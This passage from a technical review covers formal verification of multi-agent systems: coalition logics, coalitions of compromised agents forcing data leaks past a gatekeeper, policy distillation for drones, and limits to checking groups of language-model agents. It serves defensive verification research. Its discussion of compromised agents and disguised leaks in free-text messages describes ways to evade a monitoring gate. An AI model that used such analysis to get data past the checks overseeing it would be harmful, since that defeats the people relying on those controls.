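Coalition formulas can contain other coalition formulas. `⟨⟨Gate⟩⟩ G ¬⟨⟨Reader, Mailer⟩⟩ F leaked` means that the Gate can keep the office in states from which the Reader and the Mailer can't force a leak. The checker evaluates the inner formula first, labels the states where it holds, and then treats that label like any other fact.

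In this game every agent moves at every step, but software agents usually run asynchronously. A scheduler that never gave the Reader a turn would stop the coalition permanently. Alur and colleagues therefore make the scheduler a player too and require it to be fair, meaning it never ignores an agent forever. This makes the check slower. For n states, m transitions, k agents and a formula of length ℓ, the time grows with n·m·k²·ℓ instead of m·ℓ.

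### Resistance to small coalitions

The company may not know which agents an attacker will take over, but it may be willing to assume that there will be at most three. It can then require

`¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩ F leaked`

for every coalition C of up to three agents. With ten agents there are 10 single agents, 45 pairs and 120 trios, but the 120 trios are enough. If a pair can force a leak, so can any trio that contains it. The pair's strategy works whatever the others do, so it still works when the third member joins and does anything at all. Therefore, if no trio can force a leak, no pair or single agent can.

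An ordinary search for a leaking run should come first. If there is none, even all ten agents together can't cause a leak, and no coalition needs its own check. Otherwise, the number of checks rises quickly with the size of the coalition. For example, thirty agents form 4,060 groups of three and 142,506 groups of five. In the office with the Gate, all three pairs pass but the three agents together fail, so the office resists coalitions of up to two.

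Passing this check doesn't rule out a leak, because a coalition that cannot force a leak may still cause one by chance. Suppose there are two outgoing mail servers and the Gate can block only one of them at each step. A loaded Mailer picks a server at the same moment as the Gate. The Mailer can't force a leak, because the Gate might block the Mailer's choice every time, and the Gate can't prevent one either, because it might always block the other server. If the Mailer picks at random, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so repeated attempts will almost certainly cause a leak, even though `¬⟨⟨Mailer⟩⟩ F leaked` is true.

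A safer requirement is that the agents outside the coalition can prevent the leak:

`⟨⟨everyone except C⟩⟩ G ¬leaked`

The office with two servers correctly fails this test. Checking the 120 trios is again enough, because a smaller coalition leaves more agents to defend against it. The company can then program the defenders with the strategy the checker returns.

### What the checks cost

For agents that see the whole state, ATL checking takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. The number of transitions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If ten agents each choose among four moves, every state has 4¹⁰ transitions, more than a million. The number of states grows exponentially too. When engineers describe a system by its variables instead of listing its states, even a single round of the algorithm can be very hard to compute.

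ATL allows only one temporal operator for each coalition. That is often too little, because a Gate that holds every email is safe but useless. The company would rather have a Gate that never lets a record out and also lets ordinary email through:

`⟨⟨Gate⟩⟩ (G ¬leaked ∧ (G F ordinary ⇒ G F delivered))`

This means the Gate has one strategy under which no record leaks and, if the Mailer keeps sending ordinary email, some of it keeps arriving. Two separate ATL formulas couldn't express this, because a different strategy might satisfy each. The formula belongs to ATL\*, which allows any LTL goal after the coalition. ATL\* checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. This growth comes from translating the goal into an automaton, so short goals may still be manageable.

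Strategy logic also gives strategies names, so that several statements can refer to the same one. The company could require a single Gate strategy that stops the Reader and the Mailer from leaking and still lets a different pair of agents deliver a report. However, the running time of checking such statements cannot be bounded by a tower of exponentials of any fixed height.

The amount of computation verification takes also depends on what coalition members can see and remember. An agent with perfect recall can base its next move on everything it has observed so far, while a memoryless agent uses only its current observation.

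| Logic | What the coalition sees | Memory | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | whole state | makes no difference | polynomial in the size of the game |
| ATL\* | whole state | perfect recall | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL | part of the state | none | decidable, Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| ATL\* | part of the state | none | decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| ATL, single agent | part of the state | perfect recall | decidable, EXPTIME-complete |
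| ATL, larger coalitions | part of the state | perfect recall | undecidable in general |

Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions in NP.

The undecidability result in the last row requires both imperfect information and perfect recall, so it is wrong to shorten it to "ATL with imperfect information is undecidable", as people often do. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Tiplea, 2011) shows how to build, for any Turing machine, a game and a formula that is true exactly if the machine never halts. A program that could check all such games would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Dima and Tiplea attribute the result mainly to imperfect information, which is fair if we assume perfect recall, since agents that see everything are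 easy to check. But the problem is decidable for agents without memory, because they have finitely many strategies and a program could try them all. For example, a memoryless agent that can distinguish 20 situations and has 3 moves in each has 3²⁰ strategies, about 3.5 billion.

Some cases remain decidable even with perfect recall and imperfect information. One is hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves a general theorem that transfers such decidability results from games to ATL\*.

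What the Gate can force depends on what it can see and remember. If it can see whether the Mailer holds a record, it can hold email from a loaded Mailer and release the rest, which satisfies the ATL\* formula. If it can see only that an email is waiting, a memoryless Gate has to release everything or hold everything. A Gate with memory can count steps and release any email in the first two, because a leak takes at least three. After that it has to hold everything, so neither version satisfies the formula.

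A checker that considers only memoryless strategies can miss an attack that depends on memory. For possible attackers, the company can use the polynomial ATL check, which assumes that the coalition sees everything. This check takes the least computation and is also the most cautious, because a coalition that sees everything has every strategy that a coalition with a partial view has. If the full-view coalition can't force a leak, the real one can't either, whatever its memory. The company can then reserve the harder methods for defenders, whose strategies must rely only on what they can see.

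The shortcut of checking only trios can also be unreliable when agents have partial views. Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski (2025) distinguish two meanings of "can" in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*. In the objective sense, a coalition's strategy has to work from the actual initial state, while in the subjective sense it has to work from every state that some member can't tell apart from the actual one. Suppose the Reader and the Mailer know that the mail server is running, and they are joined by a third agent that doesn't know. The pair has the ability in the subjective sense, but the trio lacks it because its strategy would also have to work with the server down. Every trio could then pass the check while a pair fails it. The objective sense is safer for security checks, since an attacker may succeed without knowing in advance that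 the plan will work.

### Splitting a coalition's task

ATL is well suited to compositional reasoning. If component a alone satisfies `⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F goal`, the system that contains it does too, because a's strategy reaches the goal whatever the other components do. Alur and colleagues point out that CTL's `EF goal` may not carry over from a component to the whole system, because the other components might have to cooperate.

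Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, extended the basic assume-guarantee rule to coalitions whose members see only part of the state. In their individual scheme, each member i gets its own goal ψᵢ and an assumption Aᵢ about the agents around it:

```
With Aᵢ in place of the other agents, each member i has a strategy for ψᵢ
The agents near i behave as Aᵢ describes
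---------------------------
The coalition has a joint strategy for all the goals ψᵢ at once
```

Two agents are neighbours if one reads the other's variables, and the user sets how many steps away an agent can be and still count as "near". The scheme is sound because each member's strategy achieves its goal against any behaviour the assumption allows, including the other members' strategies. Every goal is therefore met when all the members use their strategies together.

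The scheme is also incomplete, so it sometimes fails to prove a true claim. Mikulski and colleagues show this with two trains that share a tunnel. A controller can turn the signal green for a train waiting at the entrance, and turns it red again after the train has passed through. Together the trains can ensure that both use the tunnel repeatedly. After leaving the tunnel, each train returns to the entrance only while the signal is green for the other, so the controller has to alternate between them.

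However, neither train can secure its own turns. If train 2 went straight back to the entrance every time, the controller could keep choosing train 2 and leave train 1 waiting forever. The individual scheme needs a strategy that guarantees train 1 its turns, and no such strategy exists, so a better assumption wouldn't help. The scheme can prove that the signal turns green for each train again and again, because it can make each train responsible for the other's green light.

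The group scheme solves this by dividing the coalition into groups. For each group, the checker looks for a joint strategy, again using an assumption in place of the agents outside the group. If both trains are in one group, the checker can find the strategy in which they take turns.

Mikulski and colleagues proved that the group scheme is sound and complete, but they describe the completeness as rather weak. Their proof puts the whole coalition into a single group and uses a full model of its opponents as the assumption, which leaves the original problem unchanged. The theorem guarantees that some division works, but not that any division saves time. When small assumptions exist, they can be exponentially smaller than the full model.

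Both schemes are also sound for agents with perfect recall. The individual scheme can therefore prove some claims from the undecidable row of the table, by replacing one question about a coalition with several decidable questions about single agents. The scheme is inconclusive when the local checks fail, so it doesn't contradict the undecidability result.

### Robots and voters

Mikulski and colleagues tested the schemes on robots that carry packages from a production line to a storage area. In one task, all the robots had to keep their energy above zero until at least one package arrived. Mikulski and colleagues guessed that robot 1 could deliver a package alone, so they gave it that goal and gave each of the others the goal of never running out of energy. This division is valid as long as a robot without energy can't deliver anything. In the other task, the robots worked in pairs and each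 pair had to deliver a package, so each pair formed a group.

The times are for a depth-first search for a strategy:

| Scheme | Robots | Locations | Initial energy | States, whole system | Time, whole system | States, split | Time, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| individual | 2 | 3 | 3 | 110,000 | 0.02 s | 9,116 | under 0.01 s |
| individual | 3 | 2 | 2 | 550,000 | timeout | 27,000 | under 0.01 s |
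| individual | 3 | 3 | 3 | out of memory | none | 440,000 | under 0.01 s |
| individual | 4 | 2 | 2 | out of memory | none | 520,000 | timeout |
| group | 4 | 3 | 1 | out of memory | none | 48,000 | under 0.01 s |
| group | 6 | 3 | 1 | out of memory | none | 580,000 | 0.36 s |
| group | 8 | 3 | 1 | out of memory | none | none | timeout |

Splitting the task made it possible to check only slightly larger systems. The largest checkable system grew from two robots to three under the individual scheme, and from two to six under the group scheme.

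Mikulski and colleagues also tried a faster approximate method that sometimes returns no verdict. For two robots with three locations, it ran for 13 seconds on the whole system without reaching a verdict, but after the split it confirmed the robots' ability in half a second. The method works well for single agents but poorly for coalitions, so the individual scheme produced easier problems for it. It never reached a verdict with the group scheme.

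In these experiments, people chose the goals and how to divide them. *STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022) automated the choice of assumptions. The tool combines the agents near a given agent and removes the variables that this agent can't read. It was tested on an election with a coercer who may punish voters, by checking whether voter 1 can make sure she is never punished unless she votes for candidate 1.

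| Voters | States, whole system | Time, whole system | States, with assumption | Time, with assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | under 0.1 s | 161 | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 12,167 | 0.8 s | 1,127 | under 0.1 s |
| 4 | 279,000 | out of memory | 7,889 | 0.8 s |
| 5 | out of memory | none | 55,200 | 11 s |

These times are for the approximate method, which confirmed the formula wherever it finished. Each additional voter multiplies the number of states by 23 in the whole system and by only 7 in the reduced one, but the reduced system still grows exponentially. If the pattern continued, ten voters would need more than 900 million states even with the assumption.

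The experiment is evidence about speed but shows little about elections. Voter 1 can satisfy the formula by voting for candidate 1, so the positive verdict doesn't mean she can resist the coercer. The coalition also had only one member, so there was no joint goal to divide among agents.

### Abilities that succeed with some probability

In November 2025 the same three researchers extended the schemes to systems with chance events. In probabilistic ATL, `⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥0.9 ψ` means that coalition C has a strategy that achieves ψ with probability at least 0.9, whatever the other agents do.

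Jamroga and colleagues reject the approach of finding the probability of success each member can guarantee and then combining these probabilities, but their counterexample is impossible under their own definitions. In it, agent 1 can reach p₁ with probability 0.9 and agent 2 can reach p₂ with probability 0.9, yet no run reaches both. The definitions require each agent's strategy to work whatever the other agent does, including when the other pursues its own goal. If both agents use their strategies, each goal therefore fails with probability at most 0.1, so both succeed with probability at least 0.8.

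The agents' success probabilities can be combined by adding up their failure probabilities, but the resulting bound soon becomes useless as the number of agents grows. With ten agents that each succeed with probability 0.9, the failure probabilities add up to 1, so the guaranteed probability that all ten succeed is 0.

Jamroga and colleagues propose five schemes that avoid adding up probabilities. Two of them include a condition that is too strong to be useful: the final goal must have the required probability however all the agents behave, including the coalition. A system that meets this condition doesn't need a strategy. Two others, one for individual agents and one for groups, are more promising and share the same plan:

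1. Use local checks to find strategies that are certain to achieve some helpful intermediate goals, such as each robot keeping its energy above zero.
2. Build these strategies into the model, so that the coalition has no choices left.
3. Use an ordinary probabilistic model checker to test whether the final goal has the required probability whatever the remaining agents do.

Step 3 is much easier than searching for a strategy, but it still runs on the whole system. Jamroga and colleagues suggest splitting it with the probabilistic contracts that Kwiatkowska and colleagues developed. The fifth scheme also builds the strategies into the model first, but each strategy must instead allow every run that meets the intermediate goal, even if it also allows runs that miss it. The final check then covers the probability of meeting the final goal and all the intermediate goals together. Jamroga and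 colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how large a system any of the schemes could handle.

### Tools

Four tools cover different parts of this territory.

| Tool | What it can check | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | ATL; extended versions check strategy logic and its one-goal fragment | each extension is a separate version |
| STV | one coalition with an LTL goal, for memoryless agents with partial views | no "next" operator; stores every state explicitly |
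| ATL\*AS | full ATL\*, for finite and infinite runs | agents must see the whole state |
| VITAMIN | designed for several logics and kinds of model, including ATL and strategy logic | no published measurements |

MCMAS is one of the oldest and most widely used model checkers for multi-agent systems. Ferrando and Malvone (2025), in *VITAMIN*, criticize MCMAS and STV for being hard to extend and for requiring a strong background in formal methods. They designed VITAMIN so that developers can add a logic, a kind of model or a checking method without changing the rest of the tool. Users who don't know formal methods can build a model in a web browser by answering questions about the agents, states and actions. The source code of the individual modules isn't public, and Ferrando and Malvone chose not to compare VITAMIN's speed with that of other tools.

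*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first tool built for full ATL\*. Previously, ATL\* could be checked on infinite runs only through the version of MCMAS for one-goal strategy logic. The new tool stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams. For infinite runs, it turns the problem into a parity game, in which every position has a number and the coalition wins if the lowest number that keeps recurring is even. In the paper's tests, the tool was faster than earlier ones, and it checked finite runs faster than infinite ones.

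In the option for finite runs, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli count only runs that end, so a coalition that can keep a run from ever ending satisfies every formula. If the Reader could stall forever, `⟨⟨Reader⟩⟩ F leaked` would be true even if no record ever left the company. Users should first check that no coalition can prevent the run from ending.

In the office example, MCMAS is enough to check whether the Reader and the Mailer can force a leak. ATL\*AS can check whether a Gate that sees everything can stop leaks and still let ordinary email through. STV is a better fit if the Gate sees only part of the state and a memoryless strategy is enough. All of these tools need a model of each agent's available moves and their effects. Such a model is difficult to write for an agent that is a language model, and for a controller trained on data, it leaves out what the controller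 learned to do.

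## Verifying learned policies pair by pair

A trained controller's behaviour depends on the weights of a neural network, which an ordinary model checker cannot analyse. Engineers can query the network in every state the system reaches, or replace it with a simpler copy that a model checker can analyse. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, made such copies for teams of three to seven drones that send each other messages. They then checked the drones in pairs to avoid building one large joint model. The inequality that combines the pairwise results is a theorem, but most of its inputs are estimates, and some of the published arithmetic is wrong.

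### Querying the networks in every state

*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that needs no copies. It starts in the initial state, gives each agent's network its own observation, and combines the chosen actions into one joint action. It adds only the states to which that action can lead, then repeats these steps for each new state. Because every network picks one definite action, no choices remain open and the result is a Markov chain, which a probabilistic model checker can analyse.

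In one test, four machines shared two manufacturing jobs. The full model had 10.3 million states and 2 billion transitions, and the model checker Storm ran out of memory on it after 22 minutes. The trained agents could reach only about 11,600 of those states. Checking this smaller model took over two hours and showed that the agents finished both jobs with probability 0.58. With probability 0.22, two machines tried to work on the same job at once. When Gross and colleagues simulated an attack by slightly distorting the agents' observations, the probability of running out of money rose from 0.4% to 10%.

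These results hold for the networks themselves, but the method still treats the group as one system. In a puzzle where neighbours at a table share forks, it handled up to 18 agents. With 19, the model was too large to load. The method also requires each network to choose its action from its current observation alone, whereas the drones' networks carry memory from one step to the next and depend on messages.

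### Copying networks into trees

Policy distillation means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. The simple model is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the nearest target within three cells?" that ends in an action. VIPER, an algorithm from 2018, builds such a tree for a single agent by repeating four steps:

1. Let the current tree control the agent and record the situations it gets into.
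2. Ask the network what it would have done in each situation.
3. Pick training examples, favouring situations in which a wrong action would cost the most.
4. Fit a new tree to them.

The first step matters because a tree that makes mistakes ends up in situations that the network rarely meets.

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended this to several agents in *MAVIPER*. Their simpler algorithm, IVIPER, builds each agent's tree while the other agents still use their networks. MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before choosing the next question in one agent's tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do, and it drops examples in which too few agents would act correctly.

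The difference appeared in a game where two defenders must cover two targets so that an opponent cannot tell which is real. IVIPER's defenders both focused mainly on the real target, while MAVIPER's usually took one target each. Against a range of opponents, IVIPER's team succeeded 33% of the time, and MAVIPER's succeeded 45 percentage points more often. Agents copied one at a time can therefore fail as a team for much the same reason as agents checked one at a time.

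*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) later matched this kind of performance in a fraction of the running time. Milani and colleagues limited their trees to six levels, or at most 63 questions, so that a person could read them. They measured the trees' performance but did not verify any property.

### From network to model checker

Farooq and Iqbal add that last step. Their drones fly on a 20-by-20 grid and try to capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell. It can see targets up to two cells away and exchange messages with drones up to eight cells away. Each message is one of 128 codes.

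The first stage prepares the inputs for the trees. A drone's raw observation is a list of 14 numbers, and trees trained on these alone agreed with the networks on only 78.2% of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal therefore calculated 50 informative features. Spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement to 89.4%. Message features raised it to 94.7%, and task features, such as the time remaining, raised it to 97.9%.

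In the second stage, Farooq and Iqbal fit a tree for each drone to 100,000 examples and measured agreement on another 20,000. The trees for five drones have 15 levels and about 1,800 questions each, too many for a person to read through, but an engineer can still pull out the 8 to 15 questions that lead to a particular dangerous decision. They describe a single round of fitting, without collecting new examples while the trees are in control, as VIPER does.

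The third stage translates the trees into PRISM. The model stores positions, messages and other quantities as whole numbers, so the translator has to convert every question in a tree into one about whole numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The translator rejects any question it cannot convert, but no question was rejected.

The translation also adds randomness. The drones start in random cells, and at each leaf of a tree the drone sometimes takes a random action instead of the tree's choice, with a probability based on how often that leaf was wrong on held-out examples. These random actions are meant to represent the tree's mistakes, but real mistakes may not be random. A network might differ from its tree in the same way every time two drones approach each other.

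The fourth stage checks the properties. The variables of two drones combine to give about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ possible states, but only about 160,000 are reachable, so a model of two drones is manageable, though a joint model of seven would not be.

### Adding up the pairs

A collision happens when two drones occupy the same cell. If any collision happens in a flight, at least one pair has collided. Now add up the collision probabilities of all the pairs. A flight in which one pair collides counts once in this sum, and a flight in which two pairs collide counts twice. No flight with a collision is left out, so the sum can be too high but never too low:

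`P(any collision) ≤ sum over all pairs of P(this pair collides)`

This is the union bound, the same rule that lets engineers add up the failure probabilities of several contracts. A team of N drones has N(N − 1)/2 pairs:

| Drones | Pairs | Sum over pairs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.10%, from a joint model |
| 5 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.2%, from simulation |
| 7 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.38%, from simulation |
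| 10 | 45 | 1.35%, if each pair has 0.03% | none |

The figure for ten drones, 1.35%, is already above the 1% limit, though Farooq and Iqbal describe it as "approaching" the limit. The limit on each pair gets stricter as the team grows. Thirty drones form 435 pairs, so the average pair would have to collide in fewer than 0.0023% of flights.

For the union bound, a drone pair's collision probability has to include the influence of the whole team, because a third drone can block a path or send a message that makes one of the two turn. The office example did not meet this condition. Its pairs ran without the third agent, and every pair passed even though the Reader, the Mailer and the Approver together leaked a record.

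Farooq and Iqbal include that influence without modelling the whole team by replacing the other drones with random processes. They simulated 1,000 missions and recorded how drones behaved in 48 kinds of situation, defined by grid region, number of neighbours and distance. Four of the 48 never occurred, and the median situation had 87 recorded samples. The union bound is valid for the true pair probabilities, but the ones used here are estimates, so the sum could be too low.

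### Properties that do not split

Connectivity requires every drone to be able to reach every other, either directly or through a chain of drones in range. Suppose drones A and C are out of each other's range, but B is in range of both. The pair A and C looks disconnected when checked alone, although the team is connected. Now suppose a team of four in which A and B are in range only of each other, as are C and D. Every drone has a neighbour in range, yet the team is split in two. Connectivity therefore depends on the whole set of links between drones.

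An engineer could require a stricter property that does split into pairs, such as drone 1 always staying in range of drone 2, drone 2 in range of drone 3, and so on. The union bound would apply to these links, but a team that stayed connected in some other way would fail the check.

Properties about teamwork have the same problem. One requires another drone to announce a target within ten steps of its discovery, and that news may travel through several drones. A second requires the drones to spread out, so that the farthest is more than twice as far from its target as the nearest. Farooq and Iqbal check such properties on groups of drones within communication range instead of on pairs. They acknowledge that their checks may miss effects that pass through more than two links.

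Some properties can be split further, into checks on single agents. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) define a team as violating a rule when at least one agent's own decision breaks it. Under that definition, checking every agent separately is enough. The definition works for "no drone leaves the grid" but misses collisions, since two drones can each make an acceptable move into the same empty cell. According to the survey, it is still an open question when checks on single agents guarantee a team's safety.

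### What passed and what failed

Farooq and Iqbal report that the five-drone team met 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety limits. They also simulated 10,000 flights with the original networks, but reported only six of the properties. The table shows the main results:

| Property | Required | Trees | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision happens | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
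| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep their minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team gets stuck | at most 2% | 0.8% | not reported |
| The team stays connected | at least 90% | 94.3% | not reported |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
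| Drones take different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% | not reported |

The two failures are in capturing all the targets in time and in taking different roles. Farooq and Iqbal attribute the second failure to the trees, which have no feature for an assigned role, so the drones specialize only when the opportunity arises.

The total of 16 cannot be right. Another property on the list, which supposedly passed, requires the team to capture at least three targets with probability at least 70%. There are only three targets, and every property covers the same 200 steps, so this is the same event as capturing all the targets in time, and its probability cannot be both 43.8% and at least 70%. The total is 15 if 43.8% is correct, because both properties then fail, and 17 if the 70% result is correct, because both then pass. The simulation supports the lower figure, while the 73.8% task success rate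 that Farooq and Iqbal give for the networks supports the higher one.

One of the checks was also certain to pass, because it requires every flight to end eventually and the simulator stops each flight after 200 steps.

The 1% collision limit is less authoritative than it appears. Farooq and Iqbal base it on a US Federal Aviation Administration circular, *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), which is non-binding advice to help pilots see and avoid other aircraft. Even at a 0.3% collision rate, a team that flew ten missions a day would have a collision about once a month.

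Checking took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. Farooq and Iqbal summarize these times with the formula 3.8 × N^2.9 minutes, but for five drones it gives 404 minutes instead of 52. The exponent is about right, but the constant is several times too large.

### Why message codes are easier to check

The networks in the main experiment can send only a fixed set of codes. Farooq and Iqbal compared them with TarMAC and CommNet networks, whose messages are lists of continuous numbers. PRISM needs a finite model, so they grouped those messages into 128 clusters.

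| Network | Messages | Task success | Agreement with trees | Properties met | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB | codes | 73.8% | 97.9% | 16 of 18 | 52 min |
| TarMAC | continuous | 71.8% | 86.3% | 14 of 18 | 3 h 12 min |
| CommNet | continuous | 70.2% | 84.7% | 13 of 18 | 2 h 48 min |

A tree can easily test whether a message is code 17, but it needs many splits to mark out a region in a space of 64 continuous numbers. The clustering explains little of the gap, since trees using the original continuous messages reached only 85.1% agreement.

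The three teams completed similar shares of their tasks, so the advantage of codes probably doesn't come from a better team. But it may depend on the verification method. Farooq and Iqbal note that methods that work directly on the networks might narrow the gap. With 64 codes instead of 128, agreement fell to 95.8% and the team met one fewer property.

### From the trees back to the networks

The drones will fly with the networks, so a result for the trees is useful only if it carries over. Farooq and Iqbal give a bound for this. Imagine the same flight twice, once with the trees in control and once with the networks, from the same start and with the same chance events. The two flights are identical until a tree and its network first disagree. A collision that happens only with the networks therefore requires at least one disagreement. The union bound applies again, this time to steps instead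 of pairs, and gives

`p_network ≤ p_tree + H × ε`

where H is the number of steps and ε the probability of a disagreement at each step. With the figures for five drones, this is

`0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.203`

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound of 4.2 provides no information, because a probability is never above 1. The 4.2 is the expected number of disagreements for one drone in a full flight. Any of the five drones can change the flight by disagreeing, so the bound for the team should be about 21.

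Better trees are unlikely to fix this. To keep the bound under 1% for even a single drone, the tree and the network could disagree at most once in about 28,600 decisions. The 20,000 validation examples are too few to confirm a rate that low. Deepening the trees from 15 to 20 levels raised agreement only from 97.9% to 98.3% and made the check 71% slower.

The case for the networks therefore rests on the simulation. The differences between trees and networks on the safety properties are all larger than the 95% confidence intervals, although Farooq and Iqbal state that they lie within them. For minimum distance, for example, the difference is 0.6 points and the interval is ±0.29. So the trees and the networks do behave differently, but the differences are small, and the networks did better on all six simulated properties.

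The simulation is also stronger evidence about the networks than the verified trees are. Its collision rate of 0.2% (±0.09 points) is well below the 1% limit, so the simulation alone would have been enough to check that limit. The trees are still useful for inspecting decisions and for testing other starting positions without distilling again.

According to Farooq and Iqbal, one reason the safety results carry over so well is that only 7% of the disagreements occur when another drone is within two cells. A full flight of five drones still has about 1.5 such disagreements. The 7% figure doesn't measure how reliable the trees are at close range, because drones may spend little time that close together.

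All these figures assume that the drones start in random cells. A team that takes off in a tight cluster could collide more often. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes a way to find dangerous starts in teams whose agents each estimate their future reward. Agents that share a reward should have similar estimates, so if one agent's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, the start is worth simulating. In most of the paper's experiments, this method found more failures than random or genetic search alone. It would not transfer directly to the drones, because training methods like theirs usually give the whole team one shared estimate.

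### A worst case above the limit

Farooq and Iqbal also calculate how much errors in the model of the other drones could raise the collision probability. They allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each pair, or 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points for seven drones. Adding this to 0.41% gives 2.09%, more than twice the 1% limit, although they conclude that the total stays well below the limit. For five drones, the same calculation gives 0.3% + 0.8 points = 1.1%, which is also above the limit.

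When Farooq and Iqbal repeated the check with 500 calibration flights instead of 1,000, the team's total collision probability changed by 0.08 points. This change doesn't establish a worst case. Applying it to every pair exaggerates what they observed, because it was a change in the team's total, but a single comparison also doesn't give an upper limit on the error. The true worst case is unknown and could be above or below 1%.

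The parts of the argument therefore have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The team's collision probability is at most the sum over pairs | proof |
| Each pair's model has the probability that PRISM calculates | exhaustive calculation |
| The trees act like the networks | 97.9% agreement on 20,000 examples |
| The trees' mistakes are random | assumption |
| The other drones behave as the model describes | estimates from 1,000 simulated flights |
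| The networks collide in under 1% of flights | 10,000 simulated flights from random starts |

### What interval models would add

An interval model could replace some of the estimates with bounds. It gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* explains that the query `Pmax=? [ F collide ]` then returns the highest collision probability possible within those ranges. If the ranges contain the true transition probabilities, the true collision probability lies between the lowest and highest results.

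The ranges are confidence intervals. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) give the example of a die thrown five times without a one. Hoeffding's inequality then places the probability of a one between 0 and 0.55, with 90% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Farooq and Iqbal suggest, narrows this to between 0 and 0.45. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) prefers Clopper–Pearson to Wilson intervals because its confidence level holds for any number of samples. Wilson intervals are narrower, but they can fall short of their stated confidence level when the probability is near zero, as it is for rare collisions.

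Farooq and Iqbal expect 99% intervals to be 3 to 5 percentage points wide and to raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The higher bound would still be under the limit, but it appears to be a forecast, since they used PRISM 4.7 and PRISM added interval models in version 4.8.

The intervals are also wider than forecast. With 87 samples, the interval is about 6 points wide for an action that no drone ever took, and wider for other actions. Half of the situations have 87 samples or fewer.

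A second problem is that a guarantee needs all the intervals to be correct at once, a requirement that *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also sets for its models. Five actions in each of the 44 observed situations make 220 intervals, and at 99% confidence about two of them could miss the true value. The usual solution, according to Meggendorfer and colleagues, is to divide the permitted error among all the intervals. Each interval's probability of being wrong could then be only 0.01/220, or about 0.005%, and the interval for an action that never occurred in 87 samples would be almost 12 percentage points wide. The collision bound might no longer be below 1% unless the engineers flew many more calibration missions.

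Some errors would remain even with more missions. Two drones in the same kind of situation may act differently because of something the 48 categories leave out, such as an earlier message. The intervals would also apply to the trees, so the results would still have to carry over to the networks. Farooq and Iqbal suggest adding probabilistic contracts, for example that a drone sends an "avoid" message with probability at least 0.9 when another drone is within three cells. Someone would then have to show that the trained networks satisfy these contracts.

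## Verifying groups of language-model agents

The drones chose from 128 message codes, flew in teams of fixed size and had the same task on every flight. Groups of language-model agents often have none of these limits. They exchange free text, so a single "hand over" action in a formal model represents countless messages, some of which may contain a disguised customer record. They make plans while running, so there may be no workflow to check beforehand. One agent can delegate work to another, which changes which agent holds which rights.

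Nobody can list everything a group of language-model agents might write, so researchers have verified parts of the system around the models, such as the order of messages, the rights that agents pass on and the agents' access to shared data.

### The missing question about coalitions

Among the 38 studies in their survey, Dantas and colleagues found two that verify groups of agents. One checks how manufacturing robots divide up their tasks, using LTL on a single automaton for the whole group. The other is AgentVerify, which treats the language model as an oracle inside one finite-state machine. Dantas and colleagues object that both studies reduce a distributed system to a single thread, and that neither uses ATL or any other way to check which outcomes a coalition can force.

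Combining the agents into one automaton is enough to find any run that leaks a record, because a search can cover every possible order of steps. But the automaton doesn't record which agent makes each choice, so it can't show whether the Reader and the Mailer could together force a leak whatever the Gate does.

The survey's systematic search ended in May 2026, with a few studies added up to the end of August. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026) also reports no known work that applies strategic logics to negotiation protocols for language-model agents, and presents a lighter method that checks individual messages against fixed rules during the run. Pact, a language for describing how agents interact, comes closer, because it analyses the agents' choices game-theoretically, according to *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026). Such an analysis usually predicts what agents would do given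 their goals, while ATL is used to check what they could force whatever the others want. Several papers from October and November 2026 address narrower questions, such as whether agents follow a protocol and whether delegation can give them extra rights.

The logic itself is not the obstacle. The hard part is still writing down all the moves that a real agent has.

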